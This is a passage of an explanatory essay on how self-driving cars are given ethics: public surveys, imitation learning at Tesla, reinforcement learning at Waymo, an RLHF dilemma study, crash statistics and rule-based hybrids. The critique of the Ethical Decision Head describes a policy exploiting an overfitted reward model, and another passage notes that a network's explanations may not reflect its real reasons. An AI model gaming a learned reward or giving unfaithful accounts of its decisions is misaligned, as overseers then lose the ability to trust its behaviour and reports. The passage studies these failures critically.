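All this assumes that public opinion should count. The philosopher John Harris, whom Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair discuss, thinks the Moral Machine is useless as a guide to ethics. He compares it to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. He also objects that visitors gave quick, uninformed answers as if playing a computer game, whereas real public morality develops slowly through history, art and experience.

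Bigman and Gray give an example that supports him. If the website had made visitors choose between black and white pedestrians, their combined choices might have shown a racial bias. But nobody would conclude from this that cars should be racist, or even that the visitors wanted them to be.

Defenders of such surveys reply that they never meant to settle ethics by a vote. Bonnefon says the team included status and fitness partly to make clear that nobody should follow the results blindly. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair add that leaving the matter to experts instead has problems too. They cite Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found no evidence that expertise in philosophy makes people's moral judgments less sensitive to the order and wording of the cases.

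This reply shows that philosophers can be as unreliable as everyone else, but that is no reason to trust popular opinion. Surveys are good evidence of what people will accept, which matters for a technology that needs public trust. Treating them as evidence of what is right requires some reason to think that people tend to prefer what is right. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair note that this is easier for moral relativists, who think moral truth depends on a group's beliefs and practices. Even relativists would need to address the case of a population that is 70% elderly and votes to save the elderly.

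Harris also appeals to the law, citing an 1884 English case in which a court convicted shipwrecked sailors of murder after they killed and ate a dying cabin boy to save themselves. Harris concludes that a survey cannot license cars to kill innocent people to save others. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair answer that laws can change, and that the sailors were acting in an emergency, while a regulator makes a general rule for crashes that are bound to happen. Harris could respond that planning a killing usually makes it worse. Their stronger point is that refusing to make a rule may let more people die just so that the law can't be blamed for a death.

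### Moral theory as a filter

Paulo and Kirchmair agree that preferences alone cannot justify a rule. Their book adapts Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, a method Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane developed for policy on controversial technologies. As Hölzer describes it, the method first filters out preferences that are biased or come from badly designed studies. It then compares the remaining preferences with the moral theories that philosophers take most seriously. The better a policy fits both the preferences and the theories, the stronger the case for it. Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker when the comparison is inconclusive.

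Paulo and Kirchmair use age as an example. Moral Machine visitors favoured the young, but 61.1% of participants in Bigman and Gray's second study preferred to ignore age. Moral theories also disagree. Kantians would forbid any distinction based on personal features, while utilitarians would favour younger people, who on average have more life ahead of them. Since neither public opinion nor moral theory settles the question, Paulo and Kirchmair turn to the human right to equality, which includes a ban on age discrimination in most jurisdictions, and conclude that cars should ignore age.

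In this example, the tie-breaker decides the conclusion. If the 41% from the 2025 study replaced the 61.1%, public opinion would still be divided and the conclusion would be the same. The conclusion is therefore robust, but asking the public made no difference to it. Public opinion could matter only if a large enough majority counted as a clear verdict. Hölzer complains that Paulo and Kirchmair leave largely unspecified how to balance opinion and theory, so it is hard to say how large that majority would have to be.

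He has two further doubts about the tie-breaker. The human right to equality may only repeat the Kantian's point, which would then be counted twice. Human rights may also rule out some policies without showing which of the rest is best. For instance, staying on course and choosing at random both ignore age, so the ban on discrimination gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Saving the larger group is a harder test than it first appears. The public and utilitarians clearly favour it, but other philosophers are less sure. Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1985 paper made famous the case of a bystander who can divert a trolley, but by 2008 she no longer held that the bystander may divert it. If that disagreement makes the verdict unclear, human rights would have to settle it, but the one person and the five all have a right to life.

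### Asking about risk instead of death

Hölzer would make the first filter stricter, so that policymakers rely only on studies whose scenarios reflect what cars can detect and predict. This would exclude most of the evidence above. The Moral Machine, Bigman and Gray's surveys and the 2025 study all use scenarios in which deaths are certain, and these often involve traits that a car cannot recognise.

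Geisslinger's survey in Munich meets part of this demand, since it gave people probabilities and degrees of harm, but it did not mention traffic. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, came closer by showing a representative sample of people in Germany interactive pictures of everyday traffic and asking how a self-driving car should drive. The answers differed significantly from only avoiding collisions. Participants were also willing to take on some risk themselves to make other road users safer, so the conflict that Bonnefon and colleagues found may be milder when the question is about small risks instead of certain death.

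## Training a car on human judgments and human driving

A survey covers only the situations its designers thought of. Drivers deal with thousands of others, often without being able to say what rule they followed. Goodall compared teaching ethics to a car with teaching a computer to translate. Experts had tried for years to write down the rules of translation, but programs that learned from examples later did much better. He thought learning might suit ethics too, because people can't fully put their ethics into rules.

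A car can learn from what people do on the road, from what they say a car should do, or from what they still endorse after thinking it over. These can differ a lot, so the choice between them affects how the car drives. For example, drivers might typically leave 1 metre when overtaking a cyclist but say in a survey that a car should leave 1.5. After seeing how injuries depend on speed, they might decide that the car should also slow down.

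Goodall wanted cars to learn how people ought to behave or want to behave, since that is what ethics is about. He suggested having people score possible actions in recorded and simulated crashes, without the time pressure of a real crash.

Even with time to think, people's answers depend on how a question is framed. Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, asked the British public about a self-driving bus service, using two workshops and a survey of more than 2,000 people. Workshop participants strongly suggested that the vehicles must always obey the rules of the road. But when survey respondents had to choose between breaking a rule and causing a crash with injuries, they wanted the vehicle to minimise harm. Strict obedience may have seemed more attractive when nobody mentioned that it could lead to injuries.

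There was broad support for the principle that a self-driving vehicle should not take risks to save time. Many drivers ignore this principle, so a car that copied ordinary driving closely enough would break it every day.

### Copying a driver

The simplest way to learn from driving is to record what a driver's car senses and what the driver does, then train a network to do the same. If *s*ᵢ is the sensor data at one moment, *a*ᵢ the driver's action and *π*(*s*ᵢ) the network's output, training adjusts the network to minimise

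Σ (*π*(*s*ᵢ) − *a*ᵢ)²

Training a car to drive by copying human drivers is called imitation learning. An early example was ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon University vehicle whose small neural network learned to steer from two minutes of human driving, as Goodall notes.

The formula can produce driving that no human would choose. Suppose a box is in the road, and half the recorded drivers steered 10 degrees left to avoid it and half steered 10 degrees right. The output with the smallest total error is 0 degrees, so the network learns to drive into the box. Newer planners can avoid this by learning the probability of each of several trajectories. But a planner that then takes the most likely one follows the majority, even if the minority drove more safely.

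Small mistakes can also build up. Drivers rarely stray from their lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back into it. Once the car has drifted a little, it is in a situation that is rare in the recordings, and the network is more likely to make another mistake.

Németh (2023), in *Coordinated Control Design for Ethical Maneuvering of Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a study by Cascetta and colleagues in which passengers mostly failed to tell human driving from partly automated driving. Cascetta and colleagues concluded that imitating human driving style could make the long-running ethical debates less relevant. Németh replies that this concerns driving style and not the decisions themselves. A smooth ride indeed doesn't show much about what a car would do on Goodall's bridge. Németh adds that a machine that reproduces human failings can make unethical decisions.

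### Tesla's single network

Elluswamy (2026), who leads Tesla's AI team, described a much larger descendant of ALVINN in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*. Tesla's software is a single neural network that takes in video from eight cameras, the car's speed, navigation instructions and other data. It outputs the next steering angle and the next acceleration or braking command. Elluswamy estimated that the network takes in about two billion tokens (small units of data) for every two numbers it outputs.

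The network receives so much input that it can easily learn from coincidences. It has to learn to connect the driver's braking to the signal from the vehicle ahead, rather than to something else in view. Tesla addresses this by collecting many examples of rare events. Its customers' cars can produce 500 years of driving data a day, and the team picks out unusual moments, such as a fire engine crossing the road.

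Even this much driving includes few examples of the hardest choices. At an average of 30 miles per hour, 500 years of driving is about 131 million miles. Goodall cites US figures for 2009 of one vehicle in a fatal crash for every 65 million miles driven, which would mean about two a day in Tesla's data. The drivers in those crashes would have had little time to think, so their reactions are a poor guide to what they would endorse.

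Ordinary trade-offs are far more common. Elluswamy gives the example of a car that can drive through a puddle or enter the oncoming lane to avoid it, which he calls a "tiny trolley problem". A programmer could write one rule against puddles and another against the oncoming lane, but the right choice also depends on whether anything is coming and how far ahead the car can see. Elluswamy argues that the car has to consider the whole scene at once, which separate rules cannot do. Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla, quotes him as saying that robots trained on human data learn "values that are aligned with what humans value".

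This claim is only partly right. A network can learn from many drivers how much risk they will accept to avoid a puddle, without anyone specifying the amount. But drivers who enter the oncoming lane without a clear view usually don't crash, so the recordings will contain many examples of a bad decision turning out well, and a network that copies them will learn to take the same risk. Humanising Autonomy, the industry partner of Reed and colleagues, took the opposite view to Elluswamy's, holding that opaque systems cannot derive ethical values and that people must develop these explicitly.

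### Waymo's simulator and critic

Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of good human driving. It now also trains its planner by reinforcement learning, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The planner drives in a simulator, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more reward. A separate AI model called the Critic evaluates the driving. The Critic also looks for poor driving in records of real trips, and Waymo uses improved versions of those manoeuvres as new training examples.

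A simulator lets a car practise emergencies that are too rare or dangerous to practise on a road. When Waymo (2026) introduced a new simulator in February, one of its examples was a car evading a vehicle going the wrong way. The simulated traffic also reacts to what the car does, unlike the traffic in the Munich tests.

With reinforcement learning, the car's priorities depend less on how people drive and more on how the Critic scores the driving. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic considers safety, traffic law, smooth progress and comfortable braking. These can conflict, so the scores have to weigh them against each other. Suppose the Critic deducts 1,000 points for a collision and 1 point for hard braking. The planner then learns to brake hard whenever this lowers the chance of a collision by more than 0.1 percentage points.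 If the Critic deducts 5 points for hard braking, the threshold rises to 0.5 percentage points, and the car runs a higher risk of collision in exchange for a smoother ride. Roff argues that the public should be able to question the engineers who choose such objectives.

None of these accounts from Waymo or Tesla mentions an explicit rule for dilemmas, such as whom to hit if a crash is unavoidable. Waymo has a separate layer that checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, but the posts don't describe it as choosing between victims. Németh cites a broader comparison by Martinho and colleagues, who found that the trolley problem dominates the academic literature but industry reports generally don't address it. The companies concentrate on avoiding collisions and keeping their liability low.

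If a car has no such rule, its behaviour in an unavoidable crash will depend on which trajectories its training has favoured in similar situations, and possibly nobody at the company has ever asked what it would do.

### The Ethical Decision Head

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, trained a network specifically for dilemmas. Their system is meant to take over from a car's normal planner when braking cannot prevent a collision. It can then stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. It is trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which AI companies also use to train chatbots.

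The researchers wrote 200 scenarios and described each with 40 numbers, including the car's speed, how many passengers it has and how many pedestrians are in each direction. They used 160 for training and 40 for testing. A written codebook gives the right answer to each scenario under two moral theories. The utilitarian answer is the direction with the fewest pedestrian casualties. The Kantian answer, named after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, is always to stay on course. (This is a crude version of Kant. It would have the car hit five people even when the next lane was empty.)

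Two raters from a college population, neither of whom had studied these theories, then compared pairs of trajectories and picked the more ethical one in each. Their choices trained a reward model, which gives each action in each scenario a score, *R*. The model assumes that the probability of a rater preferring trajectory A to trajectory B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*R*(B) − *R*(A)))

This works much like the voting model built from Moral Machine answers, with a slightly different curve. If A scores 1 point more than B, the probability that the rater chooses A is 73%, and if A scores 2 points more, it is 88%. Training again fits the scores to people's choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. When the model gives A an 88% chance, the penalty is 0.13 if the rater chose A and 2.13 if the rater chose B, so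 confident mistakes change the model most.

The reward model then helps to train the policy, the network that chooses the action. The policy tries an action in a scenario, and training compares the resulting reward with the one another network predicted. If the reward is higher than predicted, the policy becomes more likely to choose that action in similar scenarios. A safeguard discourages large changes in a single update. For example, if the policy has a 30% chance of swerving right and doing so earns more than predicted, the safeguard removes the incentive to raise that chance above 36%.

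The reward for each action is

*R*(total) = 0.3 *R*(base) + 0.7 *R*(learned)

*R*(base) encodes fixed safety constraints, which keep the early training stable, and *R*(learned) is the reward model's score. The learned score, which reflects human preferences, has more than twice the weight of the base reward, but the influence of each also depends on the size of its scores. The researchers rescaled the learned score and limited it to between −3 and 3, so after weighting it can add or subtract at most 2.1 points. A large enough penalty in the base reward could still outweigh it.

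The formula also has a third term, off by default, that applies a moral theory directly. The utilitarian version subtracts points for each person injured, and the Kantian version subtracts 100 points for swerving into someone.

With the Kantian answers, the system soon learned to stay on course every time. With the utilitarian answers, it matched the codebook in only 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When the researchers trained the policy on a reward from the simulated environment instead of human feedback, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

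### Did it learn human ethics?

Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the system did not fail but "learned human ethics as humans practice it". In their view, the raters preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to redirecting harm, even when redirecting it would have saved more people, and the system faithfully learned this preference.

The system's choices don't fit this explanation well. The utilitarian answer was to swerve left in 100 of the 200 scenarios, stay on course in 60, and swerve right in 40. The system never swerved left, though it did sometimes swerve right. A reluctance to act might explain staying on course too often, but it would apply to swerving in either direction.

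A system that always swerved left would match the codebook in 50% of the full set. With only 40 test scenarios, the margin of error around 42.5% runs from about 29% to 58%, so that result is not clearly worse. But it is little evidence that the system had learned to tell the scenarios apart.

The evidence for self-sacrifice is also weak. Mbrice and colleagues report that the system chose it over minimising casualties in about half the scenarios. But a system that never swerves left must get at least half the scenarios wrong, whatever its values. Also, none of the three actions is in itself self-sacrifice. Swerving right might endanger the passengers in some scenarios, but the codebook's utilitarian answers count only pedestrians, and the results don't report harm to passengers separately.

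One of the paper's figures suggests a simpler explanation. During training, the score from the reward model levelled off while the true utilitarian score kept falling. The caption attributes this to the reward model overfitting to noise in the human preferences, so that it learned accidental features of the raters' choices instead of a general pattern. A policy trained on such a model gets better at earning the model's score without getting closer to what people value. This contradicts the claim that the system learned the raters' ethics faithfully.

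To test that claim, the researchers would have to check the system against comparisons by the same raters that were not used in training. They report only how often it matched the codebook. Removing human feedback doesn't settle the matter either, because that also removes the reward model, and either could be causing the problem. A better test would keep the reward model and replace the raters' choices with ones generated from the codebook. If the system still never swerved left, the raters' choices would not be the cause. The Kantian test can't rule out this possibility, because its answer is always the same and the system never has to tell left from right.

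The two accuracy figures are not directly comparable either. The 42.5% is a test result after two million training steps, while the 90.3% is the highest point on a training curve. The 90.3% cannot be a score on the 40 test scenarios, because 36 correct answers would give 90% and 37 would give 92.5%. The gap is still large enough to show that something went wrong when the researchers added the feedback.

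Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that their finding covers only these two raters and may not hold for other people. Most people in the larger virtual-reality and survey studies favoured saving the larger group. The experiment is better evidence that a few noisy comparisons can spoil a car's training than that people's values conflict with saving lives.

More raters and better material for them to judge would help. Reed and colleagues propose showing people simulated vehicles in controlled scenes and asking how acceptable the driving was. These ratings could train a reward model on everyday risks as well as fatal dilemmas.

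### Objections to learned ethics

Goodall's main objection to learning from drivers is that they put their own safety first. To avoid a crash, a driver might push a nearby vehicle into oncoming traffic. A car that learned this realistic behaviour would protect its own passengers by endangering other people. The objection is strongest against pure imitation. Reinforcement learning can discourage such a manoeuvre, even if human drivers often make it, if the scoring counts the harm to the other vehicle.

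He also warned that a network trained on too few kinds of cases could learn morals nobody intended, much as an extremist might. Tesla's search for unusual events and Waymo's simulated emergencies both reduce this risk. But a designer can search only for kinds of events that a person or program has learned to recognise as unusual.

Another objection is that nobody can trace a network's decisions, which depend on millions of connections or more. A harm calculation, by contrast, leaves numbers that people can check. Goodall argued that if a car's makers do not know why it did something, they cannot be sure of preventing it from happening again. He cited Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who preferred decision trees because people can inspect each step.

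Elluswamy replies that engineers can attach probes to Tesla's network to produce a three-dimensional picture of what it has detected, or an explanation in words, such as that the car must turn left because of a detour sign. The picture could show investigators whether the car had detected a pedestrian. The explanation is less reliable as evidence of why the car acted. Producing one takes too long for a moving car, so Tesla can use such reasoning during training and leave it out when the car drives. The network's explanation after a crash may be plausible without describing what caused the decision.

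Waymo considers a single network too risky, partly for this reason. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car cannot reload and try again (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

Engineers can sometimes correct a fault without understanding it. Elluswamy describes a Tesla that drove too close to a pedestrian until the human driver intervened. The team recreated the scene in a simulator and checked that a newer network left the pedestrian more room. The test is useful evidence about that scene and similar ones, but whatever made the old network drive so close may also affect scenes that nobody has thought to test.

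The bias towards paying passengers that Goodall feared could also go unnoticed in an opaque network, and it might even arise without anyone deciding that passengers matter more. If the scoring penalises braking that is uncomfortable for passengers but ignores how frightening a close pass is for a cyclist, training will favour the passengers. Long-term crash statistics might reveal such a bias, and Waymo's cars have now driven far enough for the company to publish some.

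### What Waymo's safety record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The table shows crashes in which anyone was injured, whoever was at fault. The totals in the first row are calculated from Waymo's figures of 841 fewer crashes and an 82% reduction.

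| Crashes with injuries | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Involving pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Involving cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Involving motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

This is strong evidence that the cars reduce the total number of injury crashes. Part of the reduction comes from an adjustment for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that human drivers don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

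An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. It analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, whether or not anyone was hurt. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Austin was the only one of the four cities where Waymo's rate was higher, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

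Waymo's figures are also limited to surface streets, and the company says it hasn't driven enough miles to judge deaths separately. Goodall's paper shows why so many miles are needed. If human drivers are involved in a fatal crash every 65 million miles on average, the chance of driving *m* million miles without one is exp(−*m*/65). This falls to 1% at about 300 million miles, so a company would need to drive that far without a fatal crash to be 99% confident that its cars have fewer per mile than human drivers. Any fatal crash, even one that somebody else caused, would raise the distance needed.

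A further problem, according to Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of the miles reflect versions it no longer uses (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, *Fortune*). On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after three of them entered a construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Similar incidents in May had already led Waymo to make corrections, but these evidently did not solve the problem.

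The record also covers the whole service, including the separate checking layer and remote staff who can guide a car when its software is uncertain, so it doesn't show how safe the learned planner would be on its own.

Waymo's crash statistics, which cover 271 million miles, can't settle whether its cars have the hidden bias Goodall described. The injury figures are reassuring. Vulnerable road users benefited at least as much as everyone else, so the cars have not become safer for passengers at the expense of pedestrians and cyclists. The airbag figures are less even. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo car were 95% rarer than with human drivers, while crashes that set off an airbag only in another vehicle were about 56% rarer, calculated from Waymo's rates. The cars may be protecting their own passengers first, but the gap could also arise without any bias. Front airbags usually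 go off in the vehicle that runs into something, so the figures would look like this if Waymo's cars rarely hit the vehicle in front but other drivers still ran into the back of them.

Crash figures are even less informative about dilemmas. Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. The published figures don't show whether the car had a choice of whom to put at risk in any of those 3. Even if it had such a choice in one crash and chose badly by every moral theory, the reduction in serious crashes would still be about 95%.

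Better driving won't remove every such case either. Waymo also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. In the remaining 18% of those simulations, the car still crashed, and there may sometimes have been a choice about how.

A company could test that choice in a simulator by running the same unavoidable crash many times and changing only one detail, such as whether the car is carrying a passenger. If the empty car swerves into a wall to spare a cyclist but the occupied car hits the cyclist, the planner has learned to put its passenger first, and the company can decide whether it is willing to defend that priority.

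## Hybrids that combine rules, calculation and learning

Goodall proposed letting a car learn only within rules people had already agreed on, to stop it from learning the wrong priorities. His 2014 plan has three phases, each of which would start when the technology was ready.

In phase one, the car minimises overall damage under a few simple rules, such as protecting vulnerable road users first. Carmakers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists would agree on the rules and publish them, which would make it harder for a company to favour its own customers. If the rules conflict or don't cover a situation, the car should "brake and evade". In phase two, a neural network learns from people's ratings of simulated and recorded crashes and decides the cases that the rules leave open, but it can never choose something the rules forbid. In phase three, the car explains its decisions in ordinary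 language, so that people can find and correct faults in its logic.

Goodall compares this to raising a child, in which parents enforce limits on behaviour while encouraging the child to think about right and wrong. The comparison is imperfect because parents relax their limits as the child matures, while Goodall's rules would stay in place.

The software for phase two did not exist in 2014. Cars with learned planners now drive on public roads, and researchers have found several other ways to combine rules, harm calculations and learning. How they combine them determines which one takes priority when two conflict.

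### Rules as a filter

Goodall's second phase uses the rules as a filter. The network ranks the possible trajectories, the filter removes every one that breaks a rule, and the car follows the highest-ranked one left. As long as the car has perceived the scene correctly, the designers can guarantee that it won't choose a trajectory that breaks a rule, even though nobody can fully inspect the network.

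Suppose a car on a country road with a 30 km/h limit comes up behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h. Nothing is coming the other way, but a solid line down the middle forbids overtaking. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) lists three rules for a road like this: do not cross into the opposite lane, do not drive onto the pavement, and do not exceed the speed limit. A filter with these rules removes every trajectory that overtakes, so the car follows the cyclist.

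Travelling a kilometre this way takes 12 minutes instead of 2. Goodall cites older US government figures that value preventing a death at $9.1 million. By those figures, ten minutes of one passenger's time is worth about $4.40, which is equivalent to a 1 in 2 million chance of a death. Overtaking on an empty, straight road may well be less risky than that, but the filter never weighs that risk against the delay.

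A designer could add an exception for safe overtaking, but would then have to define that exception. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) shows how hard this is even for simple rules. It examines responses to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales on when a self-driving car might exceed the speed limit or mount the kerb. The 178 respondents included carmakers, police forces and charities.

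Some would never let the car exceed the speed limit, because they think a manoeuvre that needs extra speed should not have begun. Others would allow it for a few seconds, for example to finish overtaking before an oncoming vehicle arrives. Most would let the car mount the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would let it mount the kerb at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third would allow this just to keep traffic moving.

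The law doesn't settle these questions. In the UK, a driver may go onto the pavement to save a life, put out a fire or meet "any other like emergency", and very few court cases address what that covers. Other offences depend on what a competent and careful driver would do. People can apply these standards with common sense, but a filter needs a test that gives a yes or no for each trajectory, so whoever writes the test decides what the law means for every car that uses it.

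Human drivers also get some leniency. The police see few minor breaches and often give only a warning for the ones they see. A self-driving car records its own speed and position, so even its smallest breach leaves evidence. This gives its maker good reason to choose the strictest reading of every rule.

Strictness can also create risks if it makes a car harder to predict. In a later study that Reed and colleagues cite, Goodall found that other vehicles rear-ended self-driving cars 4.8 times as often as human-driven ones. He thought a likely reason was where and when the self-driving cars stopped at junctions.

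### The same overtake as a weighted sum

*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) treats the law as one reason among several. The case of the cyclist and the solid line comes from this paper and is based on a real incident in which Tesla's software stayed behind a cyclist where overtaking was illegal, and a human driver overtook.

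Their software does not plan trajectories. It takes the ones another planner has produced and scores how well each fits the reasons of three people. A policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane. A driver wants to avoid delay. The cyclist wants plenty of room and doesn't want a car close behind for long. The score of a trajectory *T* is

*S*(*T*) = *B* · Σ *w*ᵢ *F*ᵢ(*T*)

Here *F*ᵢ(*T*) is how well trajectory *T* satisfies person *i*, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the trajectory's duration. The weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1, and *B* is a balance factor that equals 1 when all the weights are equal.

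Satisfaction falls gradually, following the curve exp(−0.2*x*). For the policymaker, *x* is how many metres the car is over the line. For the driver, *x* is how many seconds the car has spent behind the cyclist past the driver's limit. The cyclist's score falls with both time and closeness.

To see what this does to the overtake, suppose that the driver and the cyclist each tolerate 5 seconds of close following. Overtaking takes 4 seconds, during which the car is 1.5 metres over the line and 1 metre closer to the cyclist than the cyclist would like. These numbers are invented, but the curves are those of Suryana and colleagues. Over 20 seconds, the scores are:

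| Trajectory | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Overtake | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

With the weighted sum, the car makes the overtake that the filter ruled out. The policymaker's score hardly drops, because the car spends only a fifth of the time over the line. For the car to stay behind, the policymaker needs more than 90% of the total weight, assuming the driver and the cyclist share the rest equally.

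The answer depends on treating compliance as a matter of degree. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that some people may instead think the car either crossed the line or didn't. If any crossing gives the policymaker a score of 0, the average for overtaking falls to 0.65, and staying behind scores slightly higher with the same equal weights. The shape of the compliance curve can therefore determine whether the car breaks the law.

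In their simulation, the planner offered four trajectories: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. With equal weights, staying behind scored lowest and overtaking with the small gap scored highest. This result is uncomfortable because the highest-scoring trajectory passes closest to the cyclist. A wider gap takes the car further over the line, so giving weight to the law favours a tighter pass. Treating a rule as one term in a sum can therefore make the car drive less safely, even when the rule exists largely for safety.

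Small changes in the weights also made the choice jump from one trajectory to another, and Suryana and colleagues offer no principled way to set them. The balance factor *B* is supposed to stop a designer from ignoring anyone. It shrinks as the weights become more unequal and reaches 0 if one person has no weight at all. But it depends only on the weights, so it multiplies the score of every trajectory by the same number. It can lower all the scores and so warn that the weights are lopsided, but it cannot change which trajectory comes first. (At 0, all the trajectories tie.)

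Because the check is separate from the planner, it works with any planner that produces several trajectories, including a learned one, and regulators could use it to test a car without seeing the company's code. But it can choose only from the trajectories the planner produces, so if all of them pass too close to the cyclist, the one with the highest score will too.

### Letting governments set the values

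Reed and colleagues propose that governments, rather than carmakers, set the weights by adopting an ethical goal function, a formula that gives each possible action a value. Every car would then take the action with the highest value. Behind the cyclist, the car would weigh the risk of a collision against factors such as the state of the road and what other road users are doing, and it would cross the line if crossing had the highest value.

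An international body, perhaps the United Nations working group on road safety, would agree on the form of the function. Each country would then consult the public and set its own values, and a car would load the local version when it crossed a border. Manufacturers could still make their cars feel comfortable or sporty within those limits.

Owners could not change the function. Other researchers had proposed an "ethical knob" that would let passengers set the car to favour themselves, favour others or treat everyone alike. Reed and colleagues reject it because, if a passenger chose the selfish setting, the car could kill a pedestrian who would otherwise have lived. Manufacturers would still have to decide what each setting does.

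*Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (Gros et al., 2024) describes how such a car could work. Learned networks recognise objects, locate the car and predict how others will move. Explicit models then plan the path, using the goal function to compare options. This separates the car's abilities from its aims, so engineers can be responsible for how well it sees and predicts, and regulators for what it tries to achieve. If a regulator decides that cyclists need more protection, someone can change a number in the goal function. A single network that turns camera images into steering commands would need retraining to make the same change, and removing the influence of a bad example is difficult without disturbing what else the network has learned.

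The separation is less clear in practice, because an engineer still decides how high the network's confidence score must be before a shape at the roadside counts as a pedestrian. That threshold affects pedestrians' safety as much as the official value does.

Both groups recommend building the function with augmented utilitarianism, a framework that considers an action's outcome, who acts, what kind of action it is and how the people affected experience it. Suppose two trajectories carry the same risk of injury, but the second takes the car slowly along the pavement past people sitting outside a café. Comparing only the risk of injury would rank the two equally. Augmented utilitarianism can rank the second lower because the people at the tables would feel threatened.

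The framework deliberately leaves the values for each society to set. This makes it flexible, but it gives no help to a government that doesn't know how to weigh a stranger's fright against a passenger's delay.

Reed and colleagues go too far when they argue that people must write the function themselves because a machine cannot learn human values from behaviour or feedback. A reward model learns a rough version of people's values from their comparisons, though the one in the Ethical Decision Head did so badly. But people must still decide whose comparisons should count, because a reward model cannot determine that.

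No such function existed when Reed and colleagues wrote in 2021. They also thought it would be hard to decide when it should apply. If it governs only emergencies, somebody must define an emergency in advance, which brings back the vague wording the function was supposed to replace. If it governs all driving, it has to cover everything from crashes to parking. Gros and colleagues admit that writing down that much explicit knowledge is slow, expensive and prone to error.

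Disagreement about the values is a smaller obstacle than the difficulty of understanding the formula. Parliaments set speed limits without everyone agreeing on them, and Reed and colleagues ask only for the same kind of democratic legitimacy. But while voters can understand a speed limit, few could tell what a formula with dozens of weights would make a car do, especially if a small change can switch the car from waiting to overtaking. Reed and colleagues suggest letting people experience the results in a simulator before the formula becomes law, and revising it later if the cars behave in ways the public won't accept.

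### Ranking people's claims

The ethical valence theory of Evans and colleagues uses ranks and thresholds where the other designs use weights. In this theory, every road user has a claim not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger if the injury would be worse. Each road user also has a valence, a rank that reflects how important society considers it to protect that kind of person. A moral profile then determines how the car balances its passengers' claims against everyone else's. The theory is a hybrid because the car calculates the harm, the valences can come from surveys, and a set of duties comes first.

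The car has three duties: not to endanger its passengers, not to endanger anyone else, and to obey traffic law. If at least one action meets all three, the car's ordinary planner decides. The ethical part takes over only when every action breaks a duty, and avoiding harm to people then comes before obeying traffic law. Following the cyclist at a safe distance breaks no duty, so the car waits without using the valences.

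If the duties were taken literally, all driving would count as an emergency, since every trip puts somebody at a little risk. Evans and colleagues avoid this by representing vehicles as rectangles and pedestrians as squares, and counting an action as harmful only if the shapes overlap. A real planner would have only probabilities, so it would need a threshold for how much risk breaks a duty.

They test the theory on a car that cannot avoid a crash. It is carrying a young passenger and two adults, and it can hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. Their sample ranking partly follows the Moral Machine results. It puts the pedestrian first, the people in the oncoming car second and the self-driving car's own passengers third. They then compare two moral profiles:

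- Risk-averse altruism protects the person with the highest rank, unless this puts the car's own passengers at severe risk.
- Threshold egoism protects the car's passengers, unless this puts someone with a higher rank at severe risk.

A risk is severe if the change of speed in the crash passes a limit, typically the point where the chance of a serious injury reaches 10%. The limit is 6.9 metres per second (25 km/h) for a pedestrian and 7.8 metres per second (28 km/h) for a frontal crash.

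| Speed of the car | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 27 km/h | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

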